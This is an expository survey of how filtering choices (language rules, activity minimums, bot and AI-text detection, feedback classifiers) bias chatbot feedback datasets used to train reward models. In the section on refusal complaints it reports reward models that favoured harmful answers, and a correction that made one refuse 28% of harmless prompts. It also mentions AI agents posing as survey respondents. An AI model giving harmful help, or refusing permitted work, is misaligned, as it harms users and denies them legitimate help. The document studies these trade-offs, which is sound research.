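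Jin and colleagues say they keep only English prompts to ensure data quality and relevance, but give no more specific reason. A stronger argument is that the rest of the pipeline may not work well in other languages. It relies on models to recognize complaints, rewrite answers and score the rewrites. If these models make more mistakes in Russian, Russian feedback could add more noise than information, and an English-speaking team might not notice.

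This argument is convincing for languages that models handle badly, but less so for Chinese, the largest group that the rule removes from WildChat. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues are pessimistic about how many languages the best models handle well, but they include Mandarin Chinese along with English. A developer who worries about quality could test the pipeline on a few hundred conversations in each major language and exclude only the languages where it fails.

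There is also some evidence that training on other languages doesn't harm a model's English. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on raw WildChat conversations, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, an English test. Meta's own chat version of the same model scored 6.26, and Vicuna, which other researchers had trained on ShareGPT conversations, scored 6.13. The differences are small, and the model learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers, which is easier than learning from complaints.

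In 2024, Dang and colleagues at Cohere found that preference training in English alone improved a model's answers in other languages, which supports starting with English. Adding preference data in more languages improved the answers further. Their final model, trained on 23 languages, won 54.4% of comparisons against Aya 23 8B, the multilingual model it was based on. These gains show that preference training in many languages can work, but the preference data was generated, so they don't show what users of those languages would have asked for.

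The other common reason is that a product serves only one language. A company with an English-only customer service bot has little use for feedback on Russian poetry. But its customers include people who speak a dialect, make mistakes or switch languages when they get annoyed, and their feedback is about the company's product. The developer could label the language of the conversation as a whole and apply that label to short follow-ups. The filter would then keep "i said 2000 + word" because the essay request before it was clearly in English.

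## Minimum activity thresholds

Developers and researchers often drop users who have fewer than a minimum number of conversations or ratings, even if a language filter kept everything those users wrote. The minimum is usually only three to ten, but it can exclude most of the people in a dataset, because a few people use a chatbot constantly and many try it once or twice.

### Why developers want a history

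Jin and colleagues set both of their minimums, three conversations for training and ten for testing, to get enough history for personalization.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describe a method in which a language model guesses why a user preferred one answer to another. The method keeps the guesses that help predict the same user's other choices, then turns them into a short description of the user. To test it, they sorted each person's preference pairs by time and used the first half to make guesses, the next 20% to check them and the last 30% for the final test. Someone with five pairs has two or three to learn from, one for checking and one or two for the test. This split needs at least three pairs, so setting the minimum at five is a judgment about how much data is enough.

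A minimum of five pairs per person excluded over 10,000 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. The same rule kept much of PRISM, whose participants each held five or six conversations as part of a study. Chatbot Arena users had no set number of conversations to complete, and many never returned. Further filters that selected for questions of taste and pairs on which AI judges disagreed reduced the Chatbot Arena group to 131 people.

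A history of feedback also helps a developer decide whether to trust someone. A person who clicks at random has a one in eight chance of agreeing with the majority three times in a row, but less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so ten times in a row.

Studies of how people change over time set their own activity minimums. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), a study of how WildChat users phrase their requests, excluded anyone with three or fewer conversations.

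| Set by | Minimum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, for training | 3 conversations | Infer what the user prefers |
| Jin and colleagues, for testing | 10 conversations | Hold out the last five |
| Ryan and colleagues | 5 preference pairs | Learn from some pairs and test on others |
| Zhu and colleagues, all users | 4 conversations | Follow changes in phrasing |
| Zhu and colleagues, "core" users | 10 conversations over at least 15 days | Follow changes over a longer period |

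### What a minimum of three removes from WildChat-4.8M

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) cleaned the larger WildChat release, leaving 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses. These totals are enough to calculate the smallest possible effect of a threshold.

Every address has at least one conversation. Setting one aside for each leaves 691,699. An address needs two of those to reach three, so at most 345,849 addresses, or 19%, can have three or more conversations. A three-conversation minimum therefore removes at least 81% of the addresses. The general formula is

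most users that can survive = (conversations − users) / (minimum − 1)

A minimum of five conversations removes at least 90% of the addresses, and a minimum of ten removes at least 95%. The real losses are probably higher, because the formula assumes that every remaining address has exactly the minimum number of conversations.

The three-conversation rule also removes at least 59% of the conversations, since each of the 1,484,782 or more dropped addresses had at least one. The rule therefore excludes people whose feedback would matter.

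However, some people probably had several of these addresses. The totals also include a surge of automated traffic after September 2024, when scripts sent many prompts built from the same templates. Hicke and Tomlinson found that templated prompts made up 39% of the whole dataset. Some of the 81% may therefore be scripts, which a developer would want to remove anyway.

The calculation gives no useful limit for WildChat-1M, the release that Jin and colleagues filtered. Zhao and colleagues counted about five conversations per address there, and the formula gives a maximum of 417,524 addresses that could pass the filter, about twice as many as the release contains. With an average of five, every address could have at least three conversations, or a small group could have nearly all of them.

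### How light users differ from heavy users

Hicke and Tomlinson's main data came from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which recognizes users by their logins and cookies. They took conversations from April to September 2024 and excluded anyone who had appeared in the previous three months, so most of the remaining people were probably new. They then drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a similar number with 50 or more. A simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. The final sample had 11,905 people and 812,650 conversations.

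They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label what each conversation was about, what the user was trying to do and whether the chatbot completed the task. These are some of the differences in topic between people active on 1–10 days and people active on 26 or more:

| Topic | Copilot, 1–10 days | Copilot, 26+ days | WildChat, 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
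| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Heavy Copilot users also held more conversations per active day than light users, sent more messages in each one and wrote longer sentences. The chatbot completed more of their tasks, with a completion rate 19 percentage points higher for summaries, 15 points higher for translations and conversions, and 8 points higher for analysis. The exception was finding a website, where the rate was 5 points lower.

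Even WildChat's light users did more programming and creative writing than Copilot's heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the two datasets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. WildChat's topics diverged from those of light Copilot users by 0.28 and from those of heavy users by 0.19. For what people were trying to do, the divergences were 0.34 and 0.26. They conclude that WildChat over-represents power users, probably because people reached it through Hugging Face. A developer who applies an activity minimum to WildChat therefore removes light users from a dataset that already has too few typical users.

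Light and heavy users differed much less within WildChat than on Copilot. A threshold may therefore change WildChat's mix of tasks less than Copilot's. It's hard to be sure, because identifying people by IP address may hide some of the difference.

### A light user is not a heavy user at an early stage

People who went on to use Copilot heavily already behaved differently from light users in their early conversations, so a developer who drops light users can't rely on those conversations to learn about them. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. The complexity of people's messages rose by 6–10% and task completion by 0–2%, while the differences between activity groups were about ten times as large.

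Across Copilot's users as a group, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2% over the six months, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of this change came from new users with different habits. A developer who looked only at the totals could easily have concluded that everyone was gradually learning to use the chatbot for harder things.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that habits stick because a chat box, unlike a menu, gives people few clues about what else they could try, so they settle for whatever worked well enough at first. Neither their study nor this one establishes the cause. In their data, people's phrasing settled within a handful of conversations, and people who experimented more at the start kept using the chatbot for longer. This study's minimum excludes people who left after one or two conversations, so it can't explain why they left. Some presumably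 got what they came for, and others got a bad answer and gave up. Excluding the second group makes users look more satisfied than they were.

The Copilot results cover only the English-language interface in 2024, and the completion labels are not very reliable. When the two researchers labeled 300 WildChat conversations, their labels matched each other on 62% and the model's on 52% and 39%. They estimate that agreement with the model would be 72% and 81% on a typical mix of conversations, since their sample contained unusually many incomplete tasks. Many of the disputed cases had no real task, such as a user who typed only "Hi", so the researchers treat completion mainly as a sign of how concrete a request was. The differences in message counts and sentence length don't depend on these labels.

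Someone who joined in late September also had no time to become a heavy user before the end date. However, later arrivals tended to behave more like heavy users, so counting them as light probably made the gap between light and heavy users look smaller. A more serious limitation is that none of these measures records which answers people preferred. Someone planning a trip may want a different kind of answer from someone debugging code, but the study doesn't test this.

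### The same practice in recommender systems

Researchers who build recommender systems, which predict what films or products people will like, have used similar thresholds. Most versions of MovieLens, a popular dataset of film ratings, include only people who rated at least 20 films. Joseph Konstan, one of its founders, gave Beel and Brunel two reasons for the threshold (*Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, 2019). Researchers needed enough ratings from each person for both training and testing, and people's first ratings depended heavily on which films the site showed to newcomers.

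Beel and Brunel sampled 70,807 people from the one version of the dataset without a 20-rating minimum. They found that applying the minimum removed 42% of users but only 5% of ratings. Across the six algorithms they tested, the typical error was 1.03 stars for people with fewer than 20 ratings and 0.84 for everyone else. Leaving out the people with fewer than 20 ratings lowered the average error by about 2%, although no algorithm had improved. It didn't change which algorithm ranked first.

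The harm from losing 42% of users and 5% of ratings depends on whether the developer wants to average over people or over ratings. If light users' preferences differ from everyone else's by 10 points, the formula from the language example gives a shift of about 4 points in the average over people and half a point in the average over ratings. With the same difference in WildChat-4.8M, a minimum of three would shift the average over addresses by at least 8 points and the average over conversations by nearly 6, so the harm is large either way.

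*Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that Beel supervised, extended the experiment to five datasets and eleven algorithms. A minimum of five interactions kept 75% of users in one dataset but only 14% in another. Many of the older algorithms scored better when both the training and test data excluded light users, especially at minimums of 50 or 100. Most of that advantage disappeared when the test data included all users.

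The ranking of the algorithms also changed. One that recommends what similar users liked usually came first in tests that excluded light users, but came sixth or lower in 12 of 25 tests that included them. This is some evidence that a filtered test can favor the wrong method, though the two kinds of test are hard to compare. One algorithm's average score was almost 14 times as high on the unfiltered tests, and including light users is unlikely to be the only reason.

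A 20-rating minimum kept 58% of MovieLens users in Beel and Brunel's 2019 study but only 15% in Winter's thesis. Beel and Brunel sampled people and kept all their ratings. Winter dropped ratings below four stars and then sampled from the rest, which cut the average from 102 ratings per person to 11. A chatbot developer who samples conversations before counting each user's total will likewise make almost everyone look like a light user.

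### When a short history is too little

The usual defense of a minimum is that one or two conversations carry too little usable information. For personalization, this is largely right. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, built a reward model that learns features of answers from everyone's choices, then learns how much each person cares about each feature:

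score for one person = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

A user's weights have to come from that user's own choices, though the features can come from other people. In tests with simulated users, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, the model reached about 70% accuracy after ten choices from a new user and adapted well after 30. Real people are less consistent and may need to make more choices.

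Ryan and colleagues also found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each extra preference pair in a user's history. But they measured accuracy at each history length only on people with at least that many pairs, so some of the rise could have come from active users being easier to predict.

The argument is much weaker for a model that everyone shares. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. The limit depends mainly on this quantity:

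B / m + W / (m × n)

Here m is the number of people, n is the number of choices from each, B measures how much the model's average error varies between people, and W measures how much the error varies within one person's choices. More choices per person reduce only the second term. If B is 1 and W is 4, the limit is 0.005 for 1,000 choices from 1,000 people and 0.014 for 1,000 choices from 100 people. For a fixed total number of choices, the limit is lowest when each person makes only one.

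The formula assumes that the people whose feedback is used are a random sample of the population the model will serve. A minimum activity threshold breaks that assumption, and the formula doesn't account for the resulting bias.

Jin and colleagues trained one model on data from their 1,268 users, who had contributed only a few interactions each, and another on a similar amount of data from just 10 heavy users. The first model did better on their test with real users' requests. But all 1,268 users had passed the three-conversation minimum, so the experiment doesn't show what people with one or two conversations would have added.

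Ryan and colleagues required at least five pairs from each user in their benchmark, but they trained an ordinary shared reward model on the unfiltered data, including data from light users, because this model needed no user histories. It predicted 68–71% of choices on Chatbot Arena, while the best of three existing personalized methods reached 61%. The test users all had at least five pairs, and the comparison doesn't isolate what the light users contributed, but it shows that a developer who needs a minimum for testing may not need one for training.

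They also trained a version of the shared model with user descriptions added. Only 4,169 of the 23,025 Chatbot Arena training examples got a description, mostly because the other users had too little data, and the rest stayed in the training set without one. Jin and colleagues could have done the same for people with one or two conversations, training on their complaints without a summary of their preferences.

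Learning from a complaint doesn't require a record of the user's other conversations either. The complaint "i said 2000 + word" is in the same conversation as the request for an essay and the answer. Light Copilot users sent fewer messages per conversation, so fewer of them probably left a complaint. But a developer can check each conversation for feedback directly, and the number of other conversations a user had is weak evidence of whether this one contains any.

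## Bot detection and upper limits on activity

Upper limits and bot checks remove accounts so active or repetitive that a developer doubts a person is behind them. The main signals are the number of conversations per user or address, repeated templates, message timing, and text that looks machine-written.

### Why developers need these filters

A few busy addresses can change the overall result. The 3,099 addresses that Hicke and Tomlinson removed from WildChat-4.8M were only 0.17% of the total, but they held about 21% of the conversations. They averaged 218 conversations each, while the remaining addresses averaged 1.4. If every conversation from the busy addresses favored long answers and the rest were evenly split, long answers would win 61% of the conversations.

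Some people also have a reason to distort feedback. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that, without defenses such as bot protection, rate limits and logins, roughly a thousand votes could change the order of models in a simulated public ranking. The operators of the real ranking knew of no such attempt at the time.

Online surveys now attract AI agents as well as people. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but their accuracy fell toward chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. These agents still behaved differently from people, and combining several behavioral clues detected them better than the best existing detector did. In the experiments behind *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents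 often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people, so a developer can catch some of them by asking whether they are AI.

### What volume, templates and timing can detect

An upper limit is easy to apply, but any particular number is hard to justify. Jin and colleagues set theirs at 100 conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson chose 161 because it was the highest count that at least ten addresses had, and they wanted to exclude shared networks, not bots. Neither paper reports testing its limit on accounts known to be automated.

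A limit per address also misses automated traffic that comes from many addresses. During the surge of scripted traffic in WildChat-4.8M, the number of addresses jumped along with the number of conversations. About 1.25 million conversations, or 39% of the dataset, were templated. Even if all 677,000 conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson removed were templated, their limits missed more than half a million templated ones. For most of their analysis, they left out everything after August 2024.

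A template rule catches this traffic more directly. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. Different people are very unlikely to type the same 500 characters by chance. Suh and colleagues' rule, which looked for repeated seven-word sequences, is more likely to flag real people, because more than 100 of them might well open with "can you help me write an essay".

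Even a long template shows only that someone copied the text or used software to send it. The most common template, which appears in 200,698 conversations, sets up a chatbot called Zexy to talk in a group chat for Blockman Go, a games app. Real people may have been talking to Zexy through somebody's script, and some may have complained about its answers.

Timing can help detect bots among accounts that send many requests, but an account with only five conversations has no daily pattern to examine. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied logs from Akamai, a company that delivers web content for other sites. Requests from a single household were irregular, while search engines' crawlers sent either a constant stream or sudden bursts. Requests from a large crowd rose and fell smoothly each day. Requests from an AI search tool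 did too, because it fetched pages whenever someone asked it a question, so its activity followed its users' habits.

### When one address is a crowd

All of these rules are harder to apply when the only identifier is an internet address. IPv4, the older and still widespread format, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the organizations that allocate them had run out of unassigned ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers now put large numbers of customers behind one address, an arrangement called carrier-grade network address translation.

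A laptop at home has a private address that works only on the home network. When the laptop contacts a chatbot, the home router replaces this address with the household's, which is normally the one the chatbot's operator sees. With carrier-grade sharing, the household's address is also private, and the internet provider's equipment replaces it with a public address that hundreds or thousands of customers may be using. The equipment tracks which connection belongs to which customer so that the answer reaches the right home. The chatbot's operator sees only the public address, and hashing it doesn't separate the customers.

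Suppose 40 people share an address and each has three conversations. Under Jin and colleagues' rules, all 40 would pass if they had separate addresses, but together they have 120 conversations, so the upper limit of 100 removes everyone. If each had only one conversation, the group would pass as a single user with 40, even though each person alone would fall below the minimum of three. The pipeline would then summarize 40 people's preferences as if they were one person's.

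There is good evidence that volume rules treat shared addresses unfairly. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, October 2025) reports on traffic at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and unwanted bots. Cloudflare's systems score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. They labeled 4.8% of requests as bot traffic at the typical shared address and 4.7% at the typical other address. The mean was lower for shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%, because some of the other addresses sent only bot traffic. Even so, Cloudflare's customers were three times as likely to rate-limit a shared address, or restrict how many requests it could make in a given time.

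The likely reason is that shared addresses are busier. They send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, according to Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, in *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*. Cloudflare found no such bias in its own bot scores, which use many features of each request, so the harm came from rules based on volume. (The bot rates come from those same scores, so they show that Cloudflare treats both kinds of address alike, but not that every label is correct.)

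The burden also varies by region. North American and European organizations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, which left fewer for places that came online later. Giotsas and Fayed found that Africa had the most distinct browsers and apps per shared address, which suggests it also has the most people per address.

Hsu and colleagues found that 1.6% of the IPv4 addresses active in one week of July 2025 were massively shared, which they estimate means at least 50 to 100 subscribers each. Those addresses sent 41.1% of the IPv4 traffic. Their share of traffic was 29% in Europe and 32% in North America, but more than half in Asia and Africa, and 97% in Somalia. Worldwide, it rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

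These figures don't show how many WildChat users lost their feedback this way. Only a few of the people sharing an address would have visited the same free chatbot, and Hicke and Tomlinson don't report how many of their 3,099 addresses were used by many people and how many by scripts. People sharing an address in a multilingual country could also easily exceed the limit of three languages.

A service with accounts can mostly avoid the problem of shared addresses by counting activity per login. Without logins, a developer can look at how varied an address's activity is, as well as how much there is. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognize shared addresses from signs such as the range of browsers used and sites visited, and it was right 98% of the time. WildChat's collectors recorded browser information, so they could have split the users behind some shared addresses into smaller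 groups.

Another option is to keep a random sample of 100 conversations from any address that exceeds the limit. In the example above, that would save 100 of the group's 120 conversations. If the address belonged to a script, 100 useless conversations would stay in the data, but the script could no longer dominate it.

### Detectors of machine-written text

A developer can also check whether the messages themselves look machine-written. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

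perplexity = exp(−(sum of log P(word | earlier words)) / number of words)

If a language model gives every word in a text a 1 in 10 chance, the text's perplexity is 10. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people who use a small vocabulary and common phrases.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had especially low perplexity. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. This fits the explanation that detectors mistake simple wording for AI writing,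 although the simplified essays also contained ChatGPT's wording.

Detectors have improved since then, but the gap in English hasn't disappeared. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no relation to perplexity, so something else probably caused the difference. They also tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias against learners. Learners' mistakes made their Czech less predictable than native pupils' writing.

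Part of the gap in English may come from what people were writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that if rigidly structured text looks more machine-like, a comparison between groups may partly measure the conditions each group writes in. It also cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues, in which learners' essays were more likely to be labeled machine-written across sixteen systems.

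How often human writing is wrongly flagged as AI-generated depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. One detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none of them, while another flagged all of them. Professional editing of the manuscripts raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% but lowered the share flagged by MAGE from 17% to 8%.

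*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for such errors. It finds that even detectors trained on labeled examples respond largely to how typical the wording is, which is what perplexity measures. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Plagramme result, so different detectors may fail for different reasons.

On longer prose, the best commercial detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages that well-known writers published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low error rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT. However, GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence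 verdicts as AI use. A developer who filters on those weaker verdicts too will therefore wrongly exclude many more people than one who filters only on confident ones.

Chat messages are also much shorter than the texts in most of these tests. Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long, while feedback messages in WildChat average around 50 words. A message like "i said 2000 + word" gives a detector almost no text to analyze. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only tool tested that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The test included some passages under 50 words, but short passages tend to be harder to identify, according to Chicago Booth's account of the study.

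A difference in error rates doesn't always mean much bias in a feedback filter. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared posts from autism forums on Reddit with posts from general ones, using an old detector built for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts by likely-autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. The difference was statistically significant, but a filter that dropped the flagged posts would keep nearly the same share of each group:

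| Test | Flagged in the first group | Flagged in the comparison group | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, seven detectors | 61.2% of TOEFL essays | 5.2% of American essays | 0.41 |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Plagramme | 23.1% of TOEFL essays | 0% of American essays | 0.77 |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Plagramme | 2% of learners' Czech essays | 1% of native pupils' Czech essays | 0.99 |
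| Chambers and Kelley, GPT-2 detector | 1.9% of likely-autistic posts | 1.5% of general posts | 1.00 |

Both ratios for English essays are below the 0.82 at which the majority flipped in the first section's example.

Small differences in flag rates grow if a single flagged message removes a user's entire history. Someone with 50 messages and a 1.9% chance of a flag on each has a 38% chance of avoiding any flags. At 1.5%, the chance is 47%, so the ratio of selection rates falls from nearly 1 per message to 0.82 per user. This assumes that each message is flagged independently. In practice, flags probably cluster on people with certain writing styles, so fewer people would lose their history, but those who did would have more in common.

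### How many flagged accounts belong to people

When bots are rare, a detector that is usually right can still flag more people than bots. Suppose 2,000 of a service's 100,000 accounts are automated, and a detector catches 90% of them, or 1,800. The number of people it flags depends on its false-positive rate, and real detectors vary widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a test on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been almost absent. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of them, or 0.01%, while an open detector flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. If detectors made mistakes on accounts at these rates, the results would be:

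| False-positive rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,800 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 35% |
| 7.9% | 1,800 | 7,742 | 81% |

The share of flagged accounts that belong to people also depends on how common bots are. If 20,000 of 100,000 accounts were automated, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 18,000 bots and 800 people, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts would belong to people. The same flag is therefore much weaker evidence of automation on a service with few bots.

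Wrongly removing 980 of 98,000 people would barely change an average if the mistakes were spread evenly. But if all 980 came from a group of 4,000 English learners, that group would lose about a quarter of its members.

### People who use translation, dictation or writing aids

A detector can correctly flag AI wording and still remove a person's feedback. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, instructed a Google model to improve the prose of published research abstracts, without limiting it to grammar corrections. Among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the revised versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, they flagged 80% and 49% of the revised versions. Given the model's instructions, the flags on the revised versions correctly detected AI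 wording, but the research was still the scientists' own.

A user might write a complaint in Vietnamese, have a program translate it and paste the English into the chat. Although the program chose the English wording, the complaint is still the user's, and the developer needs it for training. An English-only filter would drop the original, and an AI-text detector might drop the translation. Karr and colleagues didn't test translated text, so it's unclear how often this would happen.

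A text detector may not flag dictated messages, because the words are the speaker's and the software supplies only the spelling and punctuation. But *A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends tracking keystrokes to detect AI use in surveys, and a dictated message may involve no typing. A chatbot developer who used the same check could remove people who dictate because a disability makes typing difficult.

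One way to protect these users is to require two signs of automation before dropping an account. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, suppose a second check also flags 90% of bots and 1% of people, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. Requiring both flags would reduce the number of people removed from 980 to about 10, but let through 180 more bots. But the mistakes can be related. A pasted translation could trigger both a text detector and a keystroke check, so for people who rely on translation, a repeated template would be a better second sign.

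## Deciding which messages and raters are reliable

Once developers are satisfied that an account belongs to a person, they still have to decide whether each message contains feedback and whether the person judges answers carefully enough to learn from. They often use an AI classifier as a record-level filter for the first decision. For the second, they score people using attention checks, agreement with other raters, or a statistical model, and drop those who score badly. These filters remove a lot of noise, but they can also remove real feedback, such as an indirect complaint or an unusual opinion.

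### How a classifier finds feedback

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on users' reactions in WildChat-4.8M and published the instructions they gave their classifier. They first applied hand-written rules that kept only English and Chinese conversations and dropped queries of fewer than five words, conversations with more than 20 turns of history, and requests that needed images, outside documents or tools such as web search.

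They then sampled 10,000 exchanges, each with a request, an answer and the user's next message. The classifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, labeled 82% of the next messages neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

For the full dataset, they used five levels of satisfaction:

| Level | Example from the instructions | Score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is wrong." | 1 |
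| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or ambiguous | "Okay, next question." | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect answer." | 4 |

The classifier labeled a message neutral unless it contained strong evidence of an opinion. To recover some of the neutral messages, Peng and colleagues looked for ones that came within two turns of positive feedback and were similar to it in meaning. They checked 20 examples, found that 90% supported treating these messages as positive, and relabeled about 12,310 of them. They then discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples, and found little noise in the 100 they checked.

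One instruction weakens the cautious default by letting the classifier rate the assistant's answer when the user's message is unclear. The classifier can then record a good answer as positive engagement and a misleading, wrong or unsafe one as explicit rejection. These labels enter the dataset as user feedback, even though they reflect the classifier's rating of the answer.

It's unclear how many labels came from this fallback. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1 in the first sample, but by only about 2.4 to 1 in the final dataset, judging by the 29% increase in positive examples from relabeling. The broader definition of positive feedback and the relabeling explain some of this change, and the fallback may explain some of the rest.

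### Users who object to a refusal

Some users complain when a chatbot refuses to help with something harmful. If a developer treats these complaints like any others, the reward model learns to score such refusals poorly. Peng and colleagues therefore used gpt-oss-120b to recheck the negative feedback for cases where the assistant had refused a harmful or sensitive request. They treated those complaints as unjustified, which corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

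They measured the effect with a test in which the reward model picks the better of two answers. On sensitive prompts the right choice is the refusal, and on harmless prompts it is the helpful answer. These are the scores for the smaller of their two models:

| Steps included | Sensitive prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 39.7% | 95.5% |
| Relabeling neutral messages | 28.5% | 97.0% |
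| Correcting complaints about refusals | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Both | 90.4% | 72.0% |

With the relabeling already in place, the correction raised the score on sensitive prompts from 28.5% to 90.4% and lowered it on harmless ones from 97.0% to 72.0%. Scores on ordinary chat, math and coding changed by a point or less, so the drop seems limited to harmless prompts like those in the safety test.

Some correction was clearly necessary, because the uncorrected reward model preferred the harmful answer on more than 70% of sensitive prompts, and a language model trained with it would have learned to give such answers. But the corrected model preferred a refusal on 28% of harmless prompts, up from 3%. If every mistake counts equally, the correction reduces the total number of mistakes only when harmless prompts of this kind are less than about 2.5 times as common as sensitive ones. A developer who thinks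 that helping with a violent crime is much worse than refusing an innocent question would accept a higher ratio, but that is a value judgment that accuracy scores can't settle.

The definition of "harmful" is also a value judgment. The instructions list sexual content alongside violence, self-harm and illegal acts, so this check could overrule a WildChat user who writes erotica and objected to a refusal. The same instructions include a separate label for refusals of harmless requests. A developer could give complaints about those refusals more weight in training, which might recover some of the lost 25 points. Peng and colleagues don't report trying this.

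### Complaints that a classifier misses

Checking 100 of the kept examples can show whether any were mislabeled, but not how much feedback the classifier discarded. When Peng and colleagues inspected 200 messages from their first sample, they found that about 14% of the neutral ones were follow-up questions related to the previous answer, and the rest were unrelated new requests. If that holds for the whole sample, related follow-ups make up about 11% of all next messages, compared with 18% that contain explicit feedback. Someone who asks "How does this apply to Y?" may be pointing out that the answer should have covered Y, though not all of these follow-ups are complaints.

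Estimates of how much feedback people give vary a lot with the definition. Jin and colleagues found that about 36% of WildChat messages after the opening one repeated a request with feedback, twice the share of negative messages that Peng and colleagues found. The two teams used different releases and classifiers, so the definition may not account for the whole difference. Liu and colleagues relabeled a set of LMSYS conversations by hand and found 227 instances of feedback where an earlier team had marked 107. A developer using the earlier team's definition would have discarded more than half of the feedback that Liu and colleagues counted.

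A strict definition of rejection favors blunt users. "You didn't answer my question" counts as a rejection, but "Could you perhaps say a little more about the second option?" probably counts as neutral, even if the user is just as dissatisfied. Suppose 1,000 blunt users and 1,000 polite ones each get an answer that is too short. If 60% of the blunt users and 20% of the polite ones complain explicitly, the classifier keeps 600 complaints from blunt users and 200 from polite ones, and a developer reading the data would conclude that mostly blunt people wanted longer answers.

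People who leave without a word, satisfied or not, are missing altogether, because the classifier needs a next message to read.

Peng and colleagues also treated some clear complaints as noise when they built a test of whether reward models could predict users' reactions. Two of the researchers read about 1,000 examples and dropped negative feedback that reflected personal preference rather than an objectively poor answer. They removed only about 5% of the examples, but the decision is odd for a test of reactions, since personal preference is much of what feedback is supposed to reveal.

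### How many raters the checks remove

Developers who collect judgments from paid raters often check the raters too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, recruited 60 people to compare image generators and kept 29. They excluded non-native English speakers and people who submitted more than once. They also asked each person to estimate the chance that system A was better than system B, then the chance that B was better than A, and excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

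The 110% rule targets a real problem, since a rater who gives each of two systems a 70% chance of being better has contradicted themselves. The raters who passed the filter had more definite preferences, but the overall result was the same with or without it. A rule like this also favors raters who are comfortable with percentages, which has little to do with how well they judge pictures.

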